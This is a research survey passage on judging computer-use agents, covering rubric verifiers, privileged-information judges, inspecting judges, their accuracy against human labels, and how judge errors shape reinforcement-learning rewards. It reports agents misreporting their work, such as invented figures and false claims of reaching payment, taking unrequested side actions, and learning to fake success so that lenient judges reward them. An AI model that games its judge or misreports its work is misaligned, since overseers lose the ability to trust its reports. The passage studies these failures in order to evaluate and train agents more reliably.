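A rubric is a list of criteria that replaces one broad question about success with several narrower ones. WebGym's judge, for example, checks a list of facts. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, arranges its criteria in a tree. For each task, a script uses one model to extract claims such as names and prices from the agent's answer, and another to check them against the web pages the agent cites. The script then combines the results from the branches into a single score.

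The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built mostly at Microsoft, applies rubrics to whole trajectories on the web. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the instruction alone and gives each criterion a maximum number of points. It then makes a first attempt at scoring, using the agent's actions and text but no screenshots.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
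3. For each criterion, the system selects the few screenshots with the highest ratings. If there is a tie, it prefers the later ones, which show a more recent state.
4. A model examines the selected screenshots and notes what each shows about the criterion.
5. The system drops criteria that turned out not to apply and checks the rubric's other assumptions against the screenshots.
6. A model scores the rubric again. Where the agent's claims and the screenshots disagree, the screenshots decide.
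7. A model searches for side effects that the user did not ask for.
8. A model decides separately whether the user would consider the task done.

The system can also classify each failure and identify the step where it happened.

In an early version, Rosset and colleagues had the model write the rubric and score the agent's work in one call. The model wrote lenient criteria that the agent was sure to meet, or criteria that matched what the agent had done instead of what the task required, so the researchers separated the two steps.

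Early rubrics also included requirements that the task did not state. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs as well, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. The new rubric leaves out these extra requirements, and the same work passes with 5 out of 6.

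An agent should lose points only once for the same mistake. Another agent had to compare the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. It lost points for this choice but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, which was reasonable given the earlier mistake. Some criteria also depend on what the agent finds. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the criterion about the price counts only if such a flight exists.

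Rating screenshots separately for each criterion makes the judge less likely to miss evidence from the middle of a long trajectory. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria, while the last screenshot scored 10 for the purchase and 0 for identifying the product. A judge that looked only at the end would not have seen which face wash the magazines recommended.

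Scoring an agent's work twice, once without screenshots and once with them, helps expose invented claims. One agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the figure in the summary it had opened was 2.8%. Rosset and colleagues also count it as a failure when an agent does not look at everything it needed to. For example, an agent that checks only one of the two divisions in a hockey conference cannot know which team ranks highest, even if it names the right one.

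The search for side effects is separate because a rubric cannot list everything that might go wrong. In one task, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart.

The system makes 65 model calls to judge a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria, and 47 of those calls rate the screenshots. It took a lot of work to design, and has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, none of them written for a particular website.

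### One shopping task, two scores

The Universal Verifier gives each trajectory a process score and an outcome score. The process score shows how well the agent carried out the task, given the conditions it met. It is the share of available points that the agent earned:

r_process = (points earned on applicable criteria) / (maximum points on applicable criteria)

The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise.

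Suppose the rubric for the face wash gives 3 points for identifying the right product, 3 for finding it on Amazon and 4 for taking the purchase as far as the payment step. The rubric ends there because the agent should not spend money without explicit permission. The agent finds the right product, but Amazon requires a login to continue. The agent has no password, so it stops and tells the user why.

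The agent gets all 4 points for the purchase because the login wall was unavoidable and the agent reported it clearly. Its process score is (3 + 3 + 4) / 10 = 1, but its outcome score is 0 because the user is no closer to having the face wash. Other rollouts of the same task might score as follows.

| What happens | Points earned | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets the login wall and reports it | 3 + 3 + 4 of 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
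| The agent meets the login wall but claims that the product is ready for payment | 3 + 3 + 0 of 10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The agent picks the wrong product on Amazon, then reports the login wall | 3 + 0 + 4 of 10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| There is no login wall, and the agent reaches payment with the right product | 3 + 3 + 4 of 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| As above, but the agent also adds a razor nobody asked for (2 points at stake) | 3 + 3 + 4 + 0 of 12 | 0.83 | 0 |

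In GRPO, if all eight rollouts in a group meet the login wall, every outcome score is 0 and the agent learns nothing. The process scores still differ between rollouts that found the right product and those that didn't.

But a process reward can teach an agent to give up early if the judge accepts too many obstacles as unavoidable. The Universal Verifier is meant to prevent this by counting some failures as the agent's fault, such as giving up after one failed attempt or not using an available filter. Deciding which failures are the agent's fault takes judgement, and people agree less often about process than about outcome. A replica avoids this problem because its developer can start the agent already logged in.

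Outcome scores involve judgement too. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users care about their main goal and would not mind if the agent rounded $5.95 to $6, or booked a table through OpenTable when they had asked for Resy. They also assume that users would mind an unwanted warranty. These assumptions are reasonable, but some users have a reason for choosing a particular service, and a developer who wants an agent to follow instructions exactly would need a stricter judge.

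The process score is a single number for the whole trajectory, but a process reward can also apply to individual steps. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, the judge labelled each action as completing the task, making progress or not helping. Labels for each step show the agent which actions were useful, but the judge has to assess every one.

### Giving the judge facts hidden from the agent

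A judge that sees only the trajectory may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. In Gym-Anything, Aggarwal and colleagues therefore give the judge privileged information, meaning facts about the task that the agent doesn't have. A coding agent extracts these facts from the scripts that set up the environment, which often contain them, or looks them up online. For example, if a script loads a medical scan from a public dataset, the dataset may record where the tumour is.

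One task uses Aerobridge, a program for managing flights. The agent must calculate the total flight time in October 2023 for an operator called SkyHigh Surveyors and save the number of minutes in a file. The data contain two relevant flights, one from 10:00 to 10:45 on October 5 and another from 14:00 to 15:30 on October 12. The data also include flights by other operators and in other months, which the agent has to leave out. The judge is told none of this by the agent's screenshots alone, but its privileged information gives the answer:

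45 + 90 = 135 minutes

The judge accepts any total from 133 to 137 minutes. Suppose an agent overlooks the second flight and reports 45 minutes. If that flight never appeared on the screen, a judge without the privileged information would find nothing in the screenshots to contradict the answer.

The judge uses these facts to write a checklist, marks each item done or not done, and adds up the points for completed items. The flight task has five items: finding the operator's flights, picking out those in October, viewing their times, opening or creating the file, and saving the correct total. If each were worth 20 points, an agent that did everything right except the addition would score 80, although its answer would be useless. In evaluations, Aggarwal and colleagues therefore count a task as passed only if the agent gets every point.

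Privileged information has to be correct. If the set-up script fails to load the second flight, the right answer based on the agent's screen is 45, but the judge will reject it. The method also works best where developers control the data, because facts about a live website can go out of date.

### Comparing states and inspecting the software

*Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extends WebJudge to desktop tasks, where much of what matters is less visible than a filter on a web page. The extension, CUAJudge, compares the state of the environment before and after the rollout, which helps with tasks such as editing a slide or creating a chart. It must also support its decision on each key point with specific screenshots and actions. CUAJudge provides the rewards for ACuRL, a method in which an agent explores an application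 and then practises on tasks that another model generates.

Cui and colleagues let the judge look for missing evidence itself. Their system, VAGEN, first has a model summarise what the agent did at each step, leaving out its plans, which may rest on mistakes. The judge then proceeds in up to three stages:

1. It reads the summary and looks at the last screenshot. If these settle the matter, it stops.
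2. Otherwise, it opens earlier screenshots from steps that seem important.
3. If it is still unsure, it inspects the software. It can run commands, run Python code or use the mouse and keyboard as the agent did.

For the book purchase, the last screenshot may already show the completed order. If it doesn't, the judge can look back at the payment step, and if that is unclear too, it can open the order page. The judge starts with screenshots because looking at one takes less work than operating a computer. An earlier system, ProRe, relied more on inspecting the software. One model, which had no direct access to the trajectory or the software, decided what to check, and another carried out the checks. Cui and colleagues found that the first model sometimes requested checks that made no sense.

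In tests, VAGEN was less accurate without the mouse and keyboard than without commands and code. Commands mainly saved steps. This suggests that the judge could find much of the hidden evidence through the application's menus and pages, though sometimes more slowly.

An inspecting judge can change the evidence, for instance by closing a dialog box or saving a file that the agent left unsaved. Cui and colleagues also tested a version that could not change important evidence. This let them run several judgements one after another on the same final state and take the majority verdict.

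*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop. In one example, the agent had to add notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as judge without this training, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained judge requested a search for a slide without notes and stopped when the search found one, which was enough to prove that the agent had failed. Proving success would have required evidence about all the slides.

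VeriCUA divides judging between two models, a judge and a probe. The judge writes a list of checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It sends the unresolved ones to the probe, which inspects the software and reports back, at most twice per rollout. Training updates only the judge. The reward is largest for a correct verdict without the probe and smaller for a correct verdict with it. The penalty for a wrong verdict is larger if the judge did not use the probe, and the penalty for failing to reach a verdict is the largest. This encourages the judge to use the probe only when the screenshots leave real doubt.

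The judge gets only one attempt at each final state during training. Repeating the agent's actions may not recreate that state, because programs don't always respond in the same way, and two states that look identical on screen can have different files or unsaved edits. The probe's clicks also change the state. GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point, so it doesn't suit this judge. VeriCUA instead computes the mean and standard deviation over a batch of rewards for different final states.

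This avoids copying the environment, but a high reward may partly mean that the case was easy to judge. For software that runs entirely in a virtual machine, developers could in principle take a snapshot of each final state and restore it for every attempt. Cui and colleagues rejected snapshots for VAGEN because they take too much time and storage.

VeriCUA's training uses the verdicts of OSWorld's coded checks as the correct answers. Once trained, the judge can work on tasks that have no such checks, but it may also have learned to repeat the checks' mistakes.

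## How often are model judges right, and do coded checks do better?

As judges, the best general-purpose models agree with human labels on about 90% of ordinary computer-use rollouts and about 70% of hard ones. Their most common mistake is passing a rollout that failed. Coded checks do better when a program can read the result from the software and someone has tested the checks on real rollouts. Untested scripts written by an AI model can do much worse than a model judge.

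### General models as judges

AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, tested model judges on 1,302 web trajectories that experts had labelled. According to a summary by Rosset and colleagues, no judge had a precision above 70%, which means that at least three in ten of the rollouts each judge passed had failed.

Newer models do better as judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,019 trajectories from websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. It used its own tasks and rollouts because ones borrowed from existing benchmarks, as in AgentRewardBench and the later CUARewardBench, can have ambiguous instructions and wrong labels. Three people labelled each trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The model judges received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

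| Judge | Accuracy, all | Failures caught, all | Accuracy, hard | Failures caught, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

The hard set contains 284 trajectories, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on. About 70% of the trajectories are failures, so a judge that marked every one as a failure would be as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, though it would miss every success.

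Across all the judges, false positives outnumber false negatives by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest. The judges rely heavily on the agent's account. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points. A judge that depends this much on the text is easy to mislead when the agent wrongly reports success.

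Combining judges helps little, because they tend to make mistakes on the same trajectories. A majority vote of the top three was about one point more accurate than the best single judge. On 99% of trajectories, at least one judge in the pool was right, but this is weak evidence that a better way of combining them would help, since a judge that passes everything and one that fails everything would together reach 100%.

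Training the judge helps more. The same researchers trained OS-Shepherd-9B, a small open judge, on about 97,000 judgments, keeping only trajectories on which stronger judges agreed. Training raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 86.1% and the share of hard failures it caught from 14.1% to 57.6%. Judging the whole set costs $1.36 with this model and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8.

### Tests of the Universal Verifier

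Rosset and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate judge does better. They compared their Universal Verifier, which scores a rubric against selected screenshots, with WebJudge and WebVoyager's judge. Their test, CUAVerifierBench, has two sets of web trajectories from the small agent Fara-7B, one of 140 labelled by their own annotators and one of 106 labelled by outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase. The false positive rate below is the share of failed trajectories the judge passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful trajectories it fails.

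| Judge and base model | False positive rate, 140 set | False negative rate, 140 set | False positive rate, 106 set | False negative rate, 106 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier passes far fewer failures than the others, but it rejects almost a third of successes.

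The verifier's true false positive rate is probably higher than 0.01. The researchers measured it on the same 140 trajectories they had used to develop the verifier over 32 rounds of changes. The set also has only about 60 failures, and a judge that wrongly passes 3% of failures on average would have about a one in six chance of passing none of them.

The second set has a different problem, because its annotators revised their labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasoning. They had first labelled each trajectory without seeing the verdict, and the verifier rejected 62% of the trajectories they initially considered successful. After seeing the verdicts, they changed 34 of their judgments about the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. The figures in the table use the revised labels.

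Some of the changes were clearly right. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the filters correctly, so an annotator trusted its answer, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same results. In other cases the annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. Either way, the comparison favours the Universal Verifier, because the annotators never read the other judges' reasoning.

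The three judges also used different base models. Rosset and colleagues attribute their verifier's advantage to its design, but their results on the 140 trajectories suggest that the base model matters too.

| Base model | Universal Verifier: false positive / false negative rate | Simpler judge on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 / 0.12 | WebVoyager's judge: 0.45 / 0.24 |
| o4-mini | 0.15 / 0.25 | WebJudge: 0.22 / 0.33 |
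| GPT-5.2 | 0.00 / 0.28 | WebVoyager's judge: 0.10 / 0.44; WebJudge: 0.07 / 0.57 |

With each model, the Universal Verifier passes fewer failures and rejects fewer successes than the simpler judges, so its design helps. But with GPT-4o it still passes more than a third of failures. Switching the simpler judges to GPT-5.2 mainly made them stricter, so they passed fewer failures but rejected many more successes.

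### Why most of a judge's passes can be wrong

A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, as well as on the judge's error rates. Suppose an agent succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts. At the error rates from the 140 trajectories, WebJudge would pass 134 of the successes (67%) and 176 of the 800 failures (22%), so only 43% of its 310 passes would be actual successes. The Universal Verifier would pass 136 successes and 8 failures, so 94% of its passes would be actual successes.

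If p is the agent's true pass rate, FPR the judge's false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, then:

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

| Judge, and source of its error rates | Agent succeeds 5% of the time | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, 140 set | 8% | 30% | 63% |
| WebJudge, 140 set | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| Universal Verifier, 140 set | 78% | 94% | 99% |
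| Universal Verifier, 106 set | 31% | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSReward | 30% | 67% | 89% |

These error rates come from different tasks and agents, so the rows are only roughly comparable. They still show that a difference of a few percentage points in the false positive rate can change precision a lot. If the Universal Verifier's actual false positive rate were 5% instead of 1%, its precision at a 20% pass rate would fall from 94% to 77%. Precision suffers most on hard tasks, where most rollouts fail and the judge has many chances to pass a failure.

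By the same formula, a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates would have a precision of about 75% on AgentRewardBench, where only 27% of the rollouts were successful. That is only slightly better than the old limit of 70%.

The choice of judge also affects how capable an agent appears. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, and the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. For an agent based on GPT-5, the two figures were 90.6% and 71.0%.

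### How often people agree about success

All these figures are calculated as if human labels were correct, but people often disagree about whether an agent succeeded. On 103 of the Browserbase trajectories, two annotators who hadn't seen the verifier's verdict agreed 79.6% of the time about the outcome and 72.8% of the time about whether the agent had carried out the task well.

Researchers often report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

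κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 for outcomes. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, because its kappa with the human labels is 0.58. But people gave those labels after reading the verifier's reasoning. Its kappa with the labels they gave beforehand is 0.39.

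Even expert labels are open to dispute. AgentRewardBench's annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 rollouts that the annotators had labelled as successes and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

Some disagreements come from ambiguous instructions. If a user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place, it is unclear whether the agent has to mention the secondary venue in Mexico City. Others depend on the labelling rules. In OSReward, a correct answer counts as a failure if the agent did not find or confirm it in the environment, though a user who only wants the right answer might count it as a success.

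Model judges agree with people more when the questions are specific. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared a judge based on Qwen3-VL-Plus with the consensus of two annotators on 100 tasks. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 on 518 intermediate checkpoints and 0.83 on the final verdicts. The annotators and the judge both worked from the trajectory, so both could miss anything the trajectory left out. The judge gave false positives when another window hid the actual result, and false negatives when the agent reached the right state and then minimised or switched the window.

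### Model judges compared with coded checks

The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether coded checks are better than model judges. *OpenComputer* (Wei et al.) compared both with human verdicts on 120 rollouts. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 rollouts (94%), and the model judge on 95 (79%). *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal et al.) compared three verifiers with human verdicts on 60 rollouts by Gemini 3 Flash. The checklist judge, which is given facts hidden from the agent, matched the human verdict 93.3% of the time. A judge that gave a single verdict without the checklist matched it 81.7% of the time, and scripts written by a model only 43.3%.

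In both studies, the researchers tested their own method against alternatives, and the method they had developed most did best. But the two ordinary judges scored about the same, at 79% and 82%, so the results conflict mostly on the coded checks.

Wei and colleagues' checks had been tested much more, first on the running software and then on real rollouts. Their agreement with people was already 85.2% before the repairs that followed the rollout tests, so those repairs explain only part of the difference.

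Aggarwal and colleagues' scripts failed mostly because they could not read the software's data formats. The 200 applications in the study include specialist programs for medicine and astronomy, whose files are harder to interpret than spreadsheets. But unreadable files may not explain all the errors. Gemini 3 Flash passes only about 23% of these tasks, so in a typical sample, a script that failed every rollout would match human judgments about three-quarters of the time. The actual scripts matched them less often, so unless the 60 rollouts were unusual, the scripts must also have passed many failed attempts. The researchers note that scripts written by people might do better.

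By the same arithmetic, the single-verdict judge's 81.7% is only slightly better than the score for marking everything as failed. The best judge had a checklist and the hidden facts, two advantages the single-verdict judge lacked.

The tasks also differ, because Wei and colleagues favoured ones whose results a program could inspect. Their judge had particular trouble with small details and hidden evidence, such as an error message scrolled out of view in a terminal. They cite *CUAAudit*, by Sumyk and Kosovan, for the warning that a result can look right on screen when the underlying state is wrong.

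A third study, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), falls between these two. (It is not the trained judge of the same name by Wang, Lu and colleagues.) It used the same base model, Gemini 3 Flash, for every verifier. The coded check was a script that the model wrote for each task and ran once, without testing or repair. The judge saw only the last screenshot.

| Test | Coded checks | Ordinary judge | More elaborate verifier |
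|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenComputer*, 120 rollouts | 94% | 79% | none tested |
| *Gym-Anything*, 60 rollouts | 43% | 82% | 93%, checklist and hidden facts |
| *VeriCUA*, AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 82% | 78% | 91%, hybrid |
| *VeriCUA*, OSWorld | 76% | 73% | 80%, hybrid |
| *VeriCUA*, ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 77% | 72% | 86%, hybrid |

So even untested scripts can be slightly more accurate than a simple judge, if the model writing them can work out where the software stores the result. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports a similar figure, with model-generated checks agreeing with human experts on 82.5% of 160 rollouts.

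In the *VeriCUA* tests, "correct" means agreement with each benchmark's official coded check, which can itself be wrong. On OSWorld, the hybrid verifier passed 28 rollouts that the official check had failed. Sun, Yu and colleagues estimate that about 18 of these had actually succeeded. Without those 18, the hybrid's false positive rate would fall from 13.9% to about 5%. In a separate audit, their verifier contradicted the official label on 81 of 814 recorded trajectories, and a model from another family agreed with the verifier on 51 of those.

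### Which verifier suits which task

| Kind of task | Suitable verifier | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in a file or database that a program can read | Coded check, tested on real rollouts | It rejects valid alternatives or reads the wrong place |
| The developer knows the answer but the files are hard to parse | Judge with hidden facts and a checklist | The hidden facts are wrong |
| The result depends on layout or appearance | Judge with specific questions about the image | It misses small visual errors |
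| The agent works on a live website | Judge that searches the whole trajectory | It accepts false claims or cannot see the site's records |
| The task mixes stored results and appearance | Coded checks and a judge together | More cost, and some cases remain undecided |

Model judges are a worse substitute for coded checks on desktops than on phones or the web. Sun, Cheng and colleagues compared judges with the hand-written checks of existing benchmarks. The best judges' agreement with those checks was close to 90% on phones, within about six points of that on the web, and much lower on desktops.

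One way to combine the two is to give each the requirements it can assess best, as *OSWorld 2.0* does.

In CUA-GYM, Wang and colleagues use a coded check and a model judge to decide which tasks to keep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times, and both methods score every attempt. The coded check reads files and application data, but only the parts its author thought to include. The judge gets the final screenshot and a list of criteria, so it can detect missing axis labels on a chart or the wrong colours on a page. The researchers keep a task if the two average scores are close and neither is 0 or 1. If both averages are 0, they remove the task as probably impossible. Comparing the scores catches many faulty checks before training, but it misses those where the judge makes the same mistake.

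Sun, Yu and colleagues instead combine both kinds of evidence in a single verdict. Their verifier inspects the application, lists the requirements, and chooses whether to look at the screen or query files and databases. It never counts the agent's own report of success as proof. One reading of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but rejecting one takes two separate pieces of evidence. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three. The ordinary judge and the generated script both passed the attempt, but Sun and Yu's verifier found the extra recordings in the phone's media records.

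This verifier gives no verdict when the evidence is insufficient. It decided 82% of cases on AndroidWorld, 78% on OSWorld and 70% on ScienceBoard, and 95%, 89% and 92% of those verdicts were correct. The accuracy figures in the comparison table are lower because they count undecided cases as failures. On AndroidWorld, a version that could only look at the screen decided 45% of cases. Adding access to stored data raised this to 82% without adding any false positives. With the extra evidence, each case took about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script.

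## What happens when a judge's verdicts become the training reward?

A judge that is wrong one time in ten can still measure agents well. If its errors are random, they shift every agent's score predictably, and the better agent still tends to score higher. Errors can do more harm in training, where each verdict makes the actions in one rollout more or less likely. The agent's next rollouts reflect those changes, so the agent can drift towards actions the judge wrongly rewards.

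Agents improve when they train on a judge's verdicts, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. How much they improve depends largely on how many failed attempts the judge marks as successful and whether the agent learns to produce failures that look like successes.

### Why false positives usually do more harm

A judge's errors distort training in the same way as a coded check's errors, but false positives and false negatives may not do equal harm. Sumyk and Kosovan expect false positives to teach the agent bad behaviour and false negatives mainly to slow its learning.

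A simple calculation supports this for hard tasks but not for easy ones. Suppose a lenient judge passes every success and 30% of failures, and a strict judge rejects every failure and 30% of successes. The table shows how much of the learning signal remains under each judge, measured as the gap between the average advantages of real successes and real failures, divided by the same gap under a perfect judge. The calculation assumes large groups and random errors.

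| Agent's true pass rate | Signal left with the strict judge | Signal left with the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 32% |
| 20% | 81% | 56% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 80% | 56% | 81% |

When 5% of rollouts succeed, most of those the lenient judge passes are failures, while the strict judge passes only successes. When 80% succeed, the strict judge does more damage because more than half of the rollouts it rejects had succeeded. False positives usually matter more because agents have the most to learn from tasks they often fail.

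Real judges make systematic errors, which are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time, and the judge passes 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Honest attempts then earn reward 24% of the time. Suppose the agent also sometimes skips the work, opens the page where the result should appear and reports that everything is done. If the judge passes 40% of these rollouts, training will favour them over honest attempts, although none of them succeeds.

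Like other exploits, this can begin by accident, when a failed rollout happens to end on a confirmation page or with a confident summary.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, a simple formula makes the reward right on average. Sumyk and Kosovan took the idea from earlier research on noisy rewards and applied it to computer-use agents.

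Let a be the judge's false negative rate and b its false positive rate. A success passes with probability 1 − a, and a failure passes with probability b. If r is the true result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and v is the verdict, then:

E[v] = b + (1 − a − b)r

Solving for r gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (v − b) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the denominator is 0.7. A pass now earns (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.29, and a fail earns (0 − 0.1) / 0.7 = −0.14. Using unrounded values, the average rewards are:

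- Real success: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
- Real failure: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

The correction cannot identify which verdicts are wrong. If 200 of 1,000 rollouts succeed, this judge passes 160 of the successes and 80 of the failures, and all 240 receive the same reward of 1.29.

The method also requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, or the verdicts carry no useful information. If the sum is close to 1, the denominator is tiny and the correction magnifies noise. The developer must also estimate the rates from rollouts that people have labelled, so the method needs human labels before training, though not during it. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks for this calibration.

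The most doubtful assumption is that the error rates stay fixed. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that these rates may vary with the task and the interface, and may change as the agent improves. If the agent learns to make failures look like successes, the false positive rate rises above the calibrated value and the correction subtracts too little.

### What the correction achieved

Sumyk and Kosovan trained UI-TARS, an open computer-use agent, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and uses a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, judged the last screenshot. They trained one agent for all three operating systems and a separate agent for each, and tested them on a benchmark for each system.

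| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With separate agents, the corrected reward improved success by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Raw verdicts accounted for 7.5 of those points and the correction for the other 5.1. On OSWorld the correction added only 1.4 points, which is less than the 2.6-point standard error of a score of about 43% on 369 tasks. Sumyk and Kosovan report no repeated training runs.

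The paper also reports the OSWorld result inconsistently. According to its conclusion, raw verdicts slightly reduced performance, but its results table shows an increase from 28.3% to 38.5% or 41.8%.

The gains from raw verdicts are surprising given how inaccurate the judge was. On the Linux calibration tasks, it judged only about 61% of rollouts correctly, rejecting about 52% of successful rollouts and passing about 25% of failed ones. But successful rollouts were still roughly twice as likely to pass as failed ones, which was apparently enough for the agent to learn from.

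### Why the correction should make little difference

When the judge's error rates are fixed, the correction subtracts the same number from every verdict and divides the result by another fixed number. GRPO cancels both steps because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge passes two rollouts out of eight, each of the two has a raw reward of 1 and a corrected reward of 1.29. With either reward, their advantage is +1.73 and that of the other six is −0.58.

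PPO does not cancel the correction as completely. But adding a constant to every reward does not change which actions PPO favours on average, and multiplying every reward by a constant mainly changes the size of the training steps. Sumyk and Kosovan themselves note that such changes make no difference "in expectation" to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO.

The correction added only 1.6 points on average when one agent trained on all three systems, compared with 5.1 points for the separate agents. If removing bias had caused the gain, the correction should have helped the shared agent more, because it differs between systems and can change how much each one influences training. For a separate agent, it is the same for every rollout.

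Several side effects could explain the improvement instead:

- **Larger rewards.** With the Linux error rates, the correction multiplies differences in reward by about 4.4. This can act like a higher learning rate, or make the reward count for more against any other terms in the training objective.
- **Negative rewards for failure.** A critic that has not yet learned to predict rewards may start near zero. Failures then teach the agent little if they earn 0, but discourage its actions if they earn less than 0.
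- **Discounting.** Sumyk and Kosovan's formula shrinks the final reward with each step. A raw reward of 0 stays at 0, but a negative reward moves closer to 0 in a longer rollout. If rollouts vary in length, the agent has a reason to keep working instead of giving up early.
- **Chance.** A single training run can turn out well or badly for no systematic reason.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training on raw verdicts multiplied by the same factor, with and without the shift, and repeating each run several times.

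Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating error rates separately for each application or type of task. This could change PPO's results but not GRPO's, because all the rollouts in a GRPO group attempt the same task. To improve GRPO, a correction would have to treat rollouts of the same task differently, for example by giving less weight to a pass when the agent wrote a confident summary.

The formula is more useful for measuring difficulty. A judge with b = 0.1 passes 10% of rollouts on an impossible task, which makes the task look learnable. The formula corrects the estimated pass rate to 0%, but the estimate needs many rollouts. With 64 rollouts, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish an impossible task from one with a pass rate of 2%.

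### ZeroGUI: a stricter judge trains a better agent

Reducing false positives changes what the agent learns. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) compared several judge designs, all based on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They measured each judge's accuracy on human-labelled rollouts, then used it to train a version of UI-TARS with GRPO. The comparison used three OSWorld applications: the browser Chrome, the mail program Thunderbird and the media player VLC.

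We can use each judge's precision and recall (the share of real successes it passes) to calculate how many failures it would pass for every 100 real successes.

| What the judge receives | Successes passed, per 100 | Failures passed, per 100 successes | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 75 | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 62 | 53 | 25.6% |
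| All screenshots, with four votes that must all be passes | 51 | 32 | 27.2% |

The judge that recognised the most successes trained the worst agent, because the agent's text also led that judge to pass the most failed attempts. The score differences are small and come from only three applications, but they support the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

Requiring a unanimous vote helped less than it might have, because asking one model the same question several times removes its random errors but not its consistent ones. If the four votes had been independent, each with a 62% chance of passing any given success, only about 14% of successes would have received all four. The actual figure was 51%, so the votes mostly agreed, including when they were wrong.

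Training raised the agent's score on the full OSWorld benchmark from 17.7% to 20.2%. The first stage, which used only separately generated tasks, brought the score to 18.2%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the overall gain came from a second stage, in which the agent practised on OSWorld's own tasks and the judge provided the reward.

The agent also became worse at recognising impossible tasks. Judging from the reported scores, it handled about 90% of OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks correctly before training and about 70% afterwards. Yang, Su and colleagues suggest that the judge lacked the software knowledge needed to identify impossible tasks, and that false positives made the agent overconfident. They had already added impossible tasks to the training set to limit this problem.

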